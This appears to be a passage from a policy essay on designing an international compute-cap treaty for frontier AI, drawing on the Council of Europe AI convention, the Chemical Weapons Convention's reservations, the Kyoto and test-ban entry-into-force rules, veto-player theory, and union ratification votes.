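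In mid-2023 the United States proposed an opt-in clause. Each party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond the public sector, and a government that made no declaration would have no obligations covering its private companies. Euractiv pointed out that treaties normally have parties opt out instead, and that an opt-in would spare Washington the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

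Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, attributes the American position to domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the Biden administration had limited power to do so alone. Its negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public uses. The EU preferred an opt-out, partly because its AI Act would regulate companies anyway. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* reports that three industry groups wrote to the US Secretary of State to oppose binding duties for companies. They were responding to a letter from an advocacy group that wanted those duties.

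By January 2024 the talks had stalled. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The dispute was still unresolved when the final round opened in March, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

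Under the compromise in Article 3(1)(b), every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI, but it chooses how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the duty is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that voluntary measures can be enough.

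Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. That is mostly right, although the American proposal of 2023 would have let a government promise nothing about private companies, which the final text does not allow. The remaining duty is weak. If the United States ratified the convention, it could try to meet that duty by pointing to the White House accord that six companies signed in 2026.

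The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) could only give an opinion on the clause, not change it. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, her report for the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that the drafting group settled the scope too late for the full committee to debate it properly. The Assembly unanimously called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to choose full application. It also asked the ministers to delete the exemption for national defence, but they adopted the text a month later with the exemption still in it.

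Three of the 21 signatories had declared a choice by late October 2026, according to the Dutch register's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

| Party | Date | What it declared about private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, at signature | It will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them |
| Ukraine | May 2025, at signature | It will take other appropriate measures |
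| EU | May 2026, at ratification | It will apply the principles and obligations by implementing the AI Act |

Norway's promise is the broadest. The EU's declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and mentions that other EU laws may also apply. Because the declaration relies on the AI Act, weakening that law later could also weaken what the EU does under the convention. Other parties could complain that the EU was no longer meeting its obligations, but they could not object to its choice of method as they could to a reservation. Ukraine's declaration leaves its method open. Under a separate article on territory, Ukraine also declared that the convention would not apply in territory occupied by Russia until Ukraine regains control there.

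The convention permits only one reservation (Article 34), according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Article 33 lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of power between its central government and its regions. The central government must still comply and must recommend the relevant provisions to the regions. The United States, Canada and Switzerland could all use this clause, but the register lists no signatory that has done so.

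Because the convention bans reservations, governments had to argue over exceptions while drafting it. Its exemptions for national security, defence and much research apply to every party, including those that never asked for them. On national security, the two sides switched positions. Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without giving up much, while the European Commission had no mandate to agree. If reservations had been allowed, each exception could have applied only to the government that needed it, and other parties could have objected.

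The EU and its allies accepted a weaker text on companies to bring in countries that would otherwise stay out. All five governments that threatened not to sign have now signed, but none has ratified yet.

### The Senate's conditions on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles but allows reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with its object and purpose. The US Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition asserted the Senate's constitutional right to attach reservations despite the convention's ban on them. Another required a search warrant before the convention's international inspectors could enter a facility whose owner refused to admit them.

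The condition with the most direct effect on verification barred samples collected in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. Senators wanted to protect chemical companies' trade secrets. The United States attached this condition to its ratification and tied it to the verification annex, where the convention doesn't ban reservations outright. Inspectors can still test samples on site or use approved American laboratories. But if they suspected the American government of cheating, they would have to rely on laboratories in the country they were investigating. In 1998 Congress went further and passed a law allowing the President to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

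A similar condition on a compute cap could keep data from American data centres inside the United States. Inspectors might want copies of a model at two points in its training, along with the data used in between, to repeat that part of the run and check whether the results match. The company would object because those copies contain its most valuable secrets. Senators would find its objection at least as persuasive as they found the chemical industry's.

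Chinese inspectors would then have to repeat the computation on American soil. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 100 chips about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The inspectors could check a smaller sample, but they would still need machines they trusted. If they had to borrow American ones, a dishonest host might alter the results.

Negotiators could reduce this problem in advance by letting inspectors install their own sealed computers in a jointly guarded room at the data centre, and erase the data under supervision afterwards. They could also allow inspectors to take home a digital fingerprint, a short code that reveals almost nothing about a file but changes if anyone alters the file. A ban on exporting "samples" would do much less damage if it exempted these codes.

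The Senate should also expect China to copy the condition, which would require American inspectors to analyse Chinese evidence in China. Senators who mainly wanted to protect American companies might still accept that exchange, but those who supported the treaty because they distrusted China would be weakening the part they cared about most.

### Which terms of a compute cap could tolerate opt-outs?

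A useful test is whether the other parties would still keep to the cap if one party opted out of a term. For the 33-state treaty, which sets a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the answer depends on the term.

| Term | Likely effect of one party's opt-out | Could the treaty tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Developers can move their largest runs to that country | No |
| Inspection of large data centres | Others can't tell whether that country is respecting the cap | No, but parties could choose between equally strong methods |
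| Register of AI chips | Unregistered chips could supply a secret data centre | No |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Others receive fewer warnings | Yes for most states; poorly for the United States or China |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Inspectors lose one source of information | Usually |
| Compulsory settlement of disputes in court | Governments have to negotiate instead | Yes |

The cap has to bind Portugal as well as China, even though Portugal has no frontier developers and its own training runs don't threaten the cap. If a small country were exempt, a foreign company would have a reason to build a data centre there.

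Some exemptions are tolerable if the treaty limits their size. Suppose each government may keep one military data centre outside the inspection system. A centre with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, which would make the cap almost impossible to verify. With 500 chips, the same run would take about 19 months. Other governments might accept that risk if they could count the chips and the limit on their number fell as chips improved. Linking several such sites would shorten the time, so the treaty would also have to forbid it.

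Negotiators should write an exemption like this into the text, so that every government can see its size before accepting the cap. They could also list the inspection methods that are strong enough and prohibit substitutes. A government with a real objection to resident inspectors could then choose monitoring devices, but it couldn't ratify the agreement and then announce that its own software was just as good.

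## How many ratifications, and whose, should bring an agreement into force?

Suppose the 33 governments have settled the text of the compute cap, including its exemptions. They still have to decide how many of them must ratify it before it binds anyone. If the number is too low, a few cautious countries will restrain their own developers while rivals keep training, but if it is too high, one refusal can stop the cap from ever taking effect.

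Negotiators have mostly used four designs:

| Design | Example | What had to happen first | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain count | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 ratifications | 3½ years |
| A count plus a share of the problem | Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
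| A count plus a share of the problem | Paris Agreement | 55 ratifications, by countries with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |
| A few named states plus a count | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Under 2 years |
| A long list of named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by all 44 states on the list | Not in force after 30 years |

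A simple count of ratifications works when governments lose little if others stay out, as with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which needs five. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons took effect in January 2021 with no nuclear-armed members, which its supporters could accept because they mainly wanted to stigmatise the weapons. But a compute cap that took effect after any 20 ratifications could bind 20 countries with almost no frontier AI developers.

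The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until its three depositaries, all nuclear powers, had ratified it. It did not require ratification by France and China, which also had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. Requiring all five to ratify would have delayed the treaty by at least 22 years. The negotiators could proceed without two nuclear powers because their main aim was to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

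### How Russia came to decide the fate of Kyoto

When negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, no single country could stop it from entering into force. The United States had produced 36.1% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, and the others could reach the required 55% without it. After President Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, Russia could block it. Russia's share was 17.4%, so without both countries the rest could reach at most 46.5%.

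Russia used this to its advantage. In 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the Kyoto Protocol's chances. Russia ratified it in November 2004, and it took effect the following February. Ratifying required very little of Russia, because its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 and its target was only to stay at or below the 1990 level.

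Negotiators can foresee this kind of leverage with simple arithmetic. Under a share rule, one state can block an agreement if its share is larger than what the rule allows to be missing. Kyoto allowed 45% to be missing. Once the United States, with 36.1%, stayed out, any other country with more than 8.9% could block the treaty.

The Paris Agreement's rule for entry into force was based on the whole world's emissions, of which China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the agreement could have started without either. They ratified together in September 2016, the EU followed a month later, and the agreement took effect that November. The rule helped it start quickly, but so did the light obligations, since each country chose its own target. The approaching American election also gave everyone a reason to hurry.

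These conditions have to be met only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement therefore remained in force after the American withdrawals. If China left a compute cap, the United States would remain bound until it gave notice of its own withdrawal and the notice period ended. Negotiators can avoid this by providing that the cap is suspended as soon as either country leaves.

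### Why the test ban is still not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT*, 2026). The 44 listed states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted India, Pakistan and Israel on the list so that the latter three could not go on testing while others were bound.

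India objected to being on the list, announced that it would not sign, and blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, even though the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification.

The treaty suffered its next setback on 13 October 1999, when the US Senate voted 48 for and 51 against, far short of the two thirds needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, or that American laboratories could keep warheads reliable without testing. Sixty-two senators had asked their leaders to postpone the vote. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the Senate can still consent to the treaty, but no president has won the votes.

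Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. It wanted to match the status of the United States, which had declared during Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). In October 2025 Trump said he intended to resume American testing to keep up with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has warned that one country's tests could lead others to test, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

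By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for its entry into force. But only 35 of the 44 listed states had ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* gives the same count. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but currently have no ratification in place. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The most recent listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012.

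A treaty that needs ratification by every government on a long list may never enter into force, even if nearly all of them are willing. If each of 44 governments had a 98% chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 41%. With three governments it would be 94%. In practice their decisions are linked, and for the test ban this has made ratification by all of them less likely. Russia cites the United States' failure to ratify, and Pakistan has tied its position to India's. Because the treaty won't bind any government until all those on the list have ratified, a government takes little risk by ratifying early but also loses nothing by waiting.

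The treaty has still had some effect. The CTBTO has built more than 90% of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities, which detected all of North Korea's declared tests, though nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The CTBTO credits the treaty with a strong norm against testing, as countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. But the treaty doesn't account for the whole decline, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

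An unratified compute cap would probably achieve less than the nuclear test ban has. Countries with large, well-tested arsenals gave up little by ending tests, but a developer that stopped large training runs would lose business to any rival that continued.

### Why would governments set a high threshold?

A high ratification threshold can make governments join when they would otherwise free ride, staying out while benefiting from others' efforts. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how requiring a minimum number of participants can remove the temptation to free ride.

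Suppose ten states are considering an agreement. Each state that joins restrains itself, which gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 but makes the joining state lose 3. With no ratification threshold, a state that joins gains 1 and loses 3, so it is 2 worse off whatever the others do. Nobody joins, and everyone gets 0.

Now suppose the agreement starts only if all ten join. If they do, each state receives 10 in benefits and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If any state refuses, all get 0. Refusing no longer lets a state keep the benefits of the others' restraint, so all ten join.

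This fails if one state cares much less than the others. Suppose it gains only 0.2 from each participant. With all ten in, it would receive 2 and give up 3, so it refuses to join and everyone gets 0. With a threshold of nine, the other nine get 6 each, and the reluctant state gets 1.8 without joining.

The nine might still want to pay the tenth state to join. Under a threshold of ten, a payment of slightly more than 1 would make joining worthwhile for the tenth state. But its refusal would cost the others 63 in total, so it could demand far more, much as Russia did over Kyoto. Under a threshold of nine, it would need at least 2.8 to give up its free benefits, or about 0.3 from each of the others. The payment would be worth making because each of them would gain 1 from its participation, and the tenth state could no longer threaten to stop the agreement.

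A threshold of ten also has a credibility problem, even if all ten states are alike. If one refuses, the other nine can write a new agreement among themselves and get 6 each instead of nothing. The state that refused would then get 9, which is better than the 7 it would get by joining. A state that expects this will refuse. The threshold works only if governments believe that the others would accept having no agreement if one state refused.

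Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), asked why states that plan to free ride would agree to require a minimum number of participants. In their model, states choose the minimum first and decide whether to join afterwards. They accept a minimum because even a state that stays out benefits if the rule keeps others from leaving. Only some of them then join the agreement. A government's support for an entry-into-force clause is therefore poor evidence that it intends to ratify.

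### What if one outsider can do all the damage?

The example assumes that each participant adds the same benefit, so nine achieve nine tenths of what ten would. This is roughly true of cutting carbon emissions but not of eradicating a disease. As Barrett notes in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), smallpox could spread again from the last country that still had it.

If any one outsider can cause the whole harm, the participants still give up 3 each but receive nothing unless all ten join.

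| | Benefits add up | One outsider can cause the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten join | Each gets 7 | Each gets 7 |
| Nine join | Each participant gets 6 | Each participant loses 3 |
| Two join | Each participant loses 1 | Each participant loses 3 |
| Would nine go ahead without the tenth? | Yes | No |

A threshold of nine is now worse than no agreement. A threshold of ten is also credible, because nine states would have no reason to continue without the tenth. An ordinary tenth state has no reason to stay out, since there would then be no benefits to free ride on. But a state that cares little about the harm could still block the agreement. If it gains only 0.2 from each participant, it will refuse to join unless the others pay it, and they can no longer bypass it by setting a lower threshold.

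### Where does frontier AI fall?

A single country outside the agreement could be enough to cause the danger that worries MIRI most, the loss of control over a superintelligent system. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a halt has to extend to every country. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

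On these estimates, how much time a partial agreement gains depends on who stays out. The 31 NATO members other than the United States would gain almost none, while the United States and China could gain about two years by themselves. Suppose each state gains 2 from a year's delay and still loses 3 by participating. If the United States halted alone, it would be 2 worse off, but if it halted jointly with China, each would be 1 better off. If no outsider could catch up for five years, each would gain 7. These values are invented, but they show why counting ratifications without regard to whose they are is a poor rule for bringing an AI agreement into force.

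Delay is worth much more if researchers use it to make AI safer. Governments will disagree about whether that will happen and about which harms matter. Fraud and job losses grow with the number of capable systems in use, so restraint by nine countries out of ten would reduce both. A government mainly worried about jobs could reasonably accept a ratification threshold that would be useless to one worried about extinction.

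The agreement itself can also weaken outsiders. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would normally have members refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders, and Barrett gives those restrictions much of the credit for its nearly universal membership. An outsider that can't buy chips will take longer to catch up, so its refusal to join will do less damage. This works only while the supplying countries cooperate, and it does little about chips that outsiders already own or algorithms that need fewer chips.

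### Could a treaty count computing power?

A Kyoto-style rule for AI could require ratification by countries with a certain share of the world's computing power. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", largely because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. But measuring each country's share is much harder than this description suggests.

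**AI chips.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives the best public estimate of national shares. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. On these figures, the United States could meet a 55% threshold by itself. China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 85%. Above 90%, the treaty would need other countries as well as the United States and China.

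That leaves a range of only five percentage points in which the rule would require exactly the United States and China. The dataset covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so its errors could easily be larger than five points. Governments would have trouble improving on it, because both countries have military reasons to hide some of their chips. Governments would also have to agree on which country each chip counts toward. An American company might own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer, which gives three countries a claim to them.

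Old figures create another problem. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, and the Paris negotiators used a fixed table of the latest figures each country had reported, some of them already ten years old. A fixed table prevents arguments during ratification, but AI computing grows much faster than emissions. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If the world's total AI computing power grew at that rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and the original table would cover only a small part of it.

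A threshold based on countries' shares of the computation used to train frontier models would be closer to what the cap limits, but developers often keep these figures secret. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, but according to its full draft, confident estimates exist for only some models. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later training and use. A company could also change its country's share by moving one large training run abroad.

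**Chip-making equipment** is easier to count, but it gives the decision to the wrong countries. Because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, a rule based on those machines would make the Netherlands indispensable and leave China with no say. A broader measure of equipment would bring in the United States and Japan, but China's share would still be small, so the treaty could enter into force without China, one of the two countries it most needs.

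A rule based on chip production would make the cap depend on Taiwan's ratification, which China would not accept. MIRI's draft points to a nuclear precedent for getting round this. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A compute cap could use a similar arrangement. Its negotiators could also make entry into force depend on inspectors having access to the main chip factories, wherever they are, instead of counting ratifications by chip production.

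### What do the draft AI treaties provide?

Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Portugal and Iceland, for example, could bring it into force by themselves, and would then have to prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ operations while American and Chinese developers carried on. In the ten-state example, a threshold of two leaves both participants worse off than they would be without an agreement, so a careful government would wait for others to join first. The low threshold makes it easy to bring the treaty into force, but the countries that matter would have no assurance that the others would also be bound.

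Neither version of MIRI's draft has an entry-into-force clause, yet both set deadlines that run from the date of entry into force. The earlier version gives members 120 days from that date to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities, and both schedule a review conference three years after it. The revised version also uses the date to classify models. Further training of any model created before entry into force counts as "post-training", which has a limit of 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴. Two similar models could therefore face limits that differ tenfold because one was finished a week earlier, which would give developers a reason to dispute the date.

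The gap matters less if only the United States and China negotiate the text, as MIRI now envisages. The Vienna Convention's default rule would then require both to ratify, which is probably what MIRI wants, and other countries could join later. If all 33 governments negotiated the text, the same rule would let any one of them prevent the cap from taking effect, as with the test ban.

For the 33-state cap, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best model. Negotiators should name a state as one that must ratify only if the others would rather have no agreement than one without it. The United States and China meet that condition, but Portugal does not. The Netherlands meets it only if the others have no other way to control ASML's exports. Naming only the United States and China also avoids the need to measure each country's share of the world's chips.

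The number of other ratifications is harder to choose. Requiring 18 more would bring in countries that might otherwise host a developer trying to escape the cap, but slow parliaments could then delay the agreement for the two countries whose restraint matters most. The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have taken effect once all 12 signatories ratified or, after two years, once at least six with 85% of the group's combined economic output had done so. Under the second rule, the United States or Japan could still have blocked the agreement alone, but no smaller member could. A compute cap could similarly require 20 ratifications in its first six months and fewer after that, as long as they always included the United States and China.

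## Who should be able to block an agreement?

If the entry-into-force clause requires both the United States and China to ratify, either country could stop a compute cap from binding anyone. Negotiators also have to decide who can block the treaty's wording before ratification, and who can block decisions made under the treaty once it is in force.

A government with a veto over the text can stop the negotiators from adopting it. If the 33 governments work by consensus, Portugal could block the cap at this stage, even though the finished treaty could take effect without Portugal. A government with a veto over entry into force, as each of the test ban's 44 listed states has, can keep the adopted text from binding anyone. Once the treaty is in force, a government with a veto over later decisions could block changes such as a lower cap, or approval of the inspectors' budget.

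A right to be consulted includes none of these powers. The others must ask for the holder's opinion, and sometimes answer it, but can then go ahead. People sometimes mistake a strongly worded opinion for a veto. On 28 January 2026 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously rejected a draft protocol on involuntary psychiatric treatment, and some campaigners called the vote a landmark. Heuwing (2026), in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, considers that premature because the vote leaves open whether European law should regulate such treatment or abolish it, as a United Nations committee on disability rights demands.

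The vote could not legally stop the protocol either. The Assembly only advises the ministers, who adopt the Council's treaties. They had already disregarded its advice on the AI convention's defence exemption. If they adopted the protocol, each member state would still choose whether to ratify it. The Assembly's members all sit in national parliaments, so ministers can take a unanimous rejection as a sign that ratification could meet opposition at home. But work on the draft had continued after the Assembly advised against it in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2024.

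### What does each extra veto cost?

Political scientists call a person or body a "veto player" if the status quo can't change without its agreement. Tsebelis introduced the term in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), which predicts that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and their aims move further apart. For frontier AI, the status quo is no international limit, so each added veto makes it more likely that there will never be one.

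If each veto holder has a 90% chance of accepting a finished deal and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept is 59% with five holders (0.9⁵) and 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰). These figures change a great deal if the holders' decisions are linked.

| Number of veto holders | Chance that all accept if they decide independently | If they always decide alike | If no two ever refuse the same deal |
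|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0% |

In the last column, each holder refuses one deal in ten, and always a different one. With ten holders, somebody therefore refuses every deal.

Real governments fall between these extremes. Allies tend to like the same deals, while a clause that reassures the United States may be unacceptable to China. The state of world politics also affects everyone at once. Suppose relations are good 80% of the time, and each of ten veto holders accepts 99% of the time when relations are good and 54% of the time when they are bad. Each holder accepts 90% of the time overall, but all ten accept 72% of the time, compared with 35% if their decisions were independent.

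*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) explains that some extra vetoes don't rule out any deals. The earlier scale of strictness runs from 0 for no agreement to 10 for a ban on nearly all frontier training. A government that wants a 3 prefers anything below 6 to no agreement, and one that wants a 7 prefers any point on the scale. A third government that wants a 5 would accept every deal that both of the others accept, so its veto makes no difference. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A government that wants a 1 would accept only deals below 2, so giving it a veto would rule out most of the deals the others would accept.

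This result assumes that governments care only about strictness. The government that wants a 5 might also worry about inspectors in its military laboratories. It could then block a deal that the others would accept, so they have not absorbed it. It might also threaten to refuse a deal it likes, hoping to get something in return for its consent.

Side payments can therefore help or hurt the chances of an agreement. If a deal produces gains of 60 and one veto holder would lose 5 from it, the others can pay that holder 6 and keep most of the gains. But if ten holders each insisted on 7, their demands would total 70, more than the deal produces.

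The history of the European Union supports the theory. Until 1987 its governments normally needed unanimity to make decisions, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then let a large majority decide, and Tsebelis notes that governments introduced hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But they had already agreed that they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

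Vetoes also make promises last longer, which matters to a government that gives up a technological lead in return for a limit on its rival. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* argues that, contrary to the usual view, a country with many veto players can keep its policies stable without being slow to adapt them, because players who expect to bargain again can agree to change a policy without abandoning it. The United States and China would have to bargain repeatedly under a compute cap, but they have little history of cooperation on AI.

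### Should everyone affected have a veto?

A common argument for wider vetoes is that people should have power over decisions that affect them. *Position* (2025) argues that every person and community affected by AI has a "right to AI", meaning a right to shape, criticise and govern it. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes growing local opposition to data centres and says that people affected by decisions about AI lack meaningful influence over those decisions.

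A veto forces others to deal with an objection, whereas a right to comment may achieve nothing. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that public spending, and the taxes to pay for it, should have nearly unanimous support. A measure that everybody accepts leaves nobody worse off in their own judgement. By the same reasoning, a veto would protect a country with no AI industry from a deal in which the United States and China shared the benefits of AI and left everyone else with the risks.

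Consent may also improve compliance. A government that could have refused a treaty can't easily claim that others imposed it, and a company that helped write a reporting rule is more likely to know how to follow it. The effect has limits, since the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice.

Critics argue that vetoes encourage hold-outs. A single veto holder can delay an agreement that nearly everyone else wants, as the Belgian region of Wallonia did with the EU's trade deal with Canada. Supporters of the veto answer that the other parties can compensate anyone with a real grievance. That is possible, but those parties may struggle to tell a real grievance from an invented one.

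A veto over a treaty also protects the status quo. Tsebelis points out that whether this is good depends on what one thinks of the status quo. In frontier AI, a few companies now train ever larger models without asking the rest of the world. If being affected entitles people to block a limit on training, it ought to entitle them to block the training too. A rule that gave them only the first power would favour the developers. Someone who expects AI mainly to cure diseases could reply that a limit would do more harm than the training, so supporters of the limit should have to win everyone's consent. A voting rule can't resolve this disagreement about the effects of AI.

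It is also unclear who would hold the vetoes. Letting everyone affected decide is circular, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, but someone has to choose the voters first. Suppose only countries with frontier developers negotiate a compute cap, because the cap restricts only them. A larger group might have added a scheme to share AI chips with poorer countries. The people who would have benefited from that scheme count as unaffected only because nobody invited them. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give virtually everybody in the world a vote on virtually everything.

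A narrower definition has its own problems. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask which interests should count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. Nobody can identify the people actually affected by a compute cap until afterwards. Identifying those probably affected requires forecasts that experts dispute. And if advanced AI could cause human extinction, every person alive is possibly affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't be used for its original purpose, deciding who belongs in the electorate. The paper also questions why people with unequal stakes should have equal rights to take part.

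Giving about 190 governments a veto each would make an agreement almost impossible, so the affected-interests argument supports giving everyone a say much better than it supports giving everyone a veto. Goodin accepts that a worldwide electorate is not feasible and looks to international law for second-best protection. A treaty capping compute could similarly give outside countries a right to compensation if a party breaks the cap and harms them, whether or not they had a vote on the treaty.

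### Employers, workers and Greenlanders

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919 and now a UN agency, gives people outside government votes on the text of a treaty. Each member country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, employers have 25% of the votes, so they can't block a convention by themselves, but they can if slightly more than one in six government delegates join them.

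Employers have also blocked a convention by abstaining. In 2005 the conference voted 288 to 8 for a convention on work in fishing. Abstentions don't count towards the quorum, and because most employers abstained, the vote fell one short of it. Two years later the conference adopted a revised text by 437 to 2.

Employers and workers have no vote on whether a convention binds their country. Each government must normally put the text before its legislature, or whichever body has the power to act on it, within a year, but no country has to ratify it.

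A conference on frontier AI could copy this arrangement, with one delegate from each country's AI developers and one from its public. The United States and China could easily fill the developers' seats, but most countries have no frontier developer. The public's seats would be even harder to fill, because people affected by AI have no organisation that could choose and instruct a delegate, as trade unions could when the ILO gave workers a vote.

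Greenland has a different kind of say, based on territory. On 22 September 2026, the Danish government concluded an agreement with Greenland and the United States on American military access to the island. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November, and Denmark's approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to 0, according to Libnanews (2026). Denmark then had to notify Washington before the agreement could become binding.

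Greenland has less legal power than the order of the votes suggests. Under its Self-Government Act of 2009, the Danish government must consult Greenland's government before concluding a treaty of particular importance to the island. Denmark may go ahead without Greenland's consent, but the treaty should then have as little effect there as possible. A defence agreement about Greenland would be nearly useless under that restriction, so in this case the right to be consulted was close to a veto.

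A compute cap could give host countries a similar power. If the parties wanted to gather AI chips into a few monitored data centres, a country could refuse to host one, but it could not stop the others from building theirs or applying the cap.

### Union members' votes on AI terms

Hollywood's actors and writers have repeatedly voted on fixed texts that include rules on AI. At the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, the national board approves a deal before the members vote on it. Members can't amend the deal, and SAG-AFTRA explained in 2023 that it becomes valid only if a majority of those who vote accept it.

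The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA both voted on their main film and television contracts in 2023, after long strikes, and again in 2026, without a strike. The unions announced the 2023 results. The 2026 figures come from WGA (2026), Screen Daily and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

| Contract | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 99% | 1% | 8,525 valid votes |
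| Actors, 2023 | 78.33% | 21.67% | 38.15% |
| Writers, 2026 | 90.38% | 9.62% | 4,738 of more than 11,000 members |
| Actors, 2026 | 91.42% | 8.58% | 19.25% |

Actors also approved smaller contracts with AI terms. A commercials contract passed with 96.90% of the vote in May 2025, according to SAG-AFTRA, and a video game contract passed with 95.04% that July, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025).

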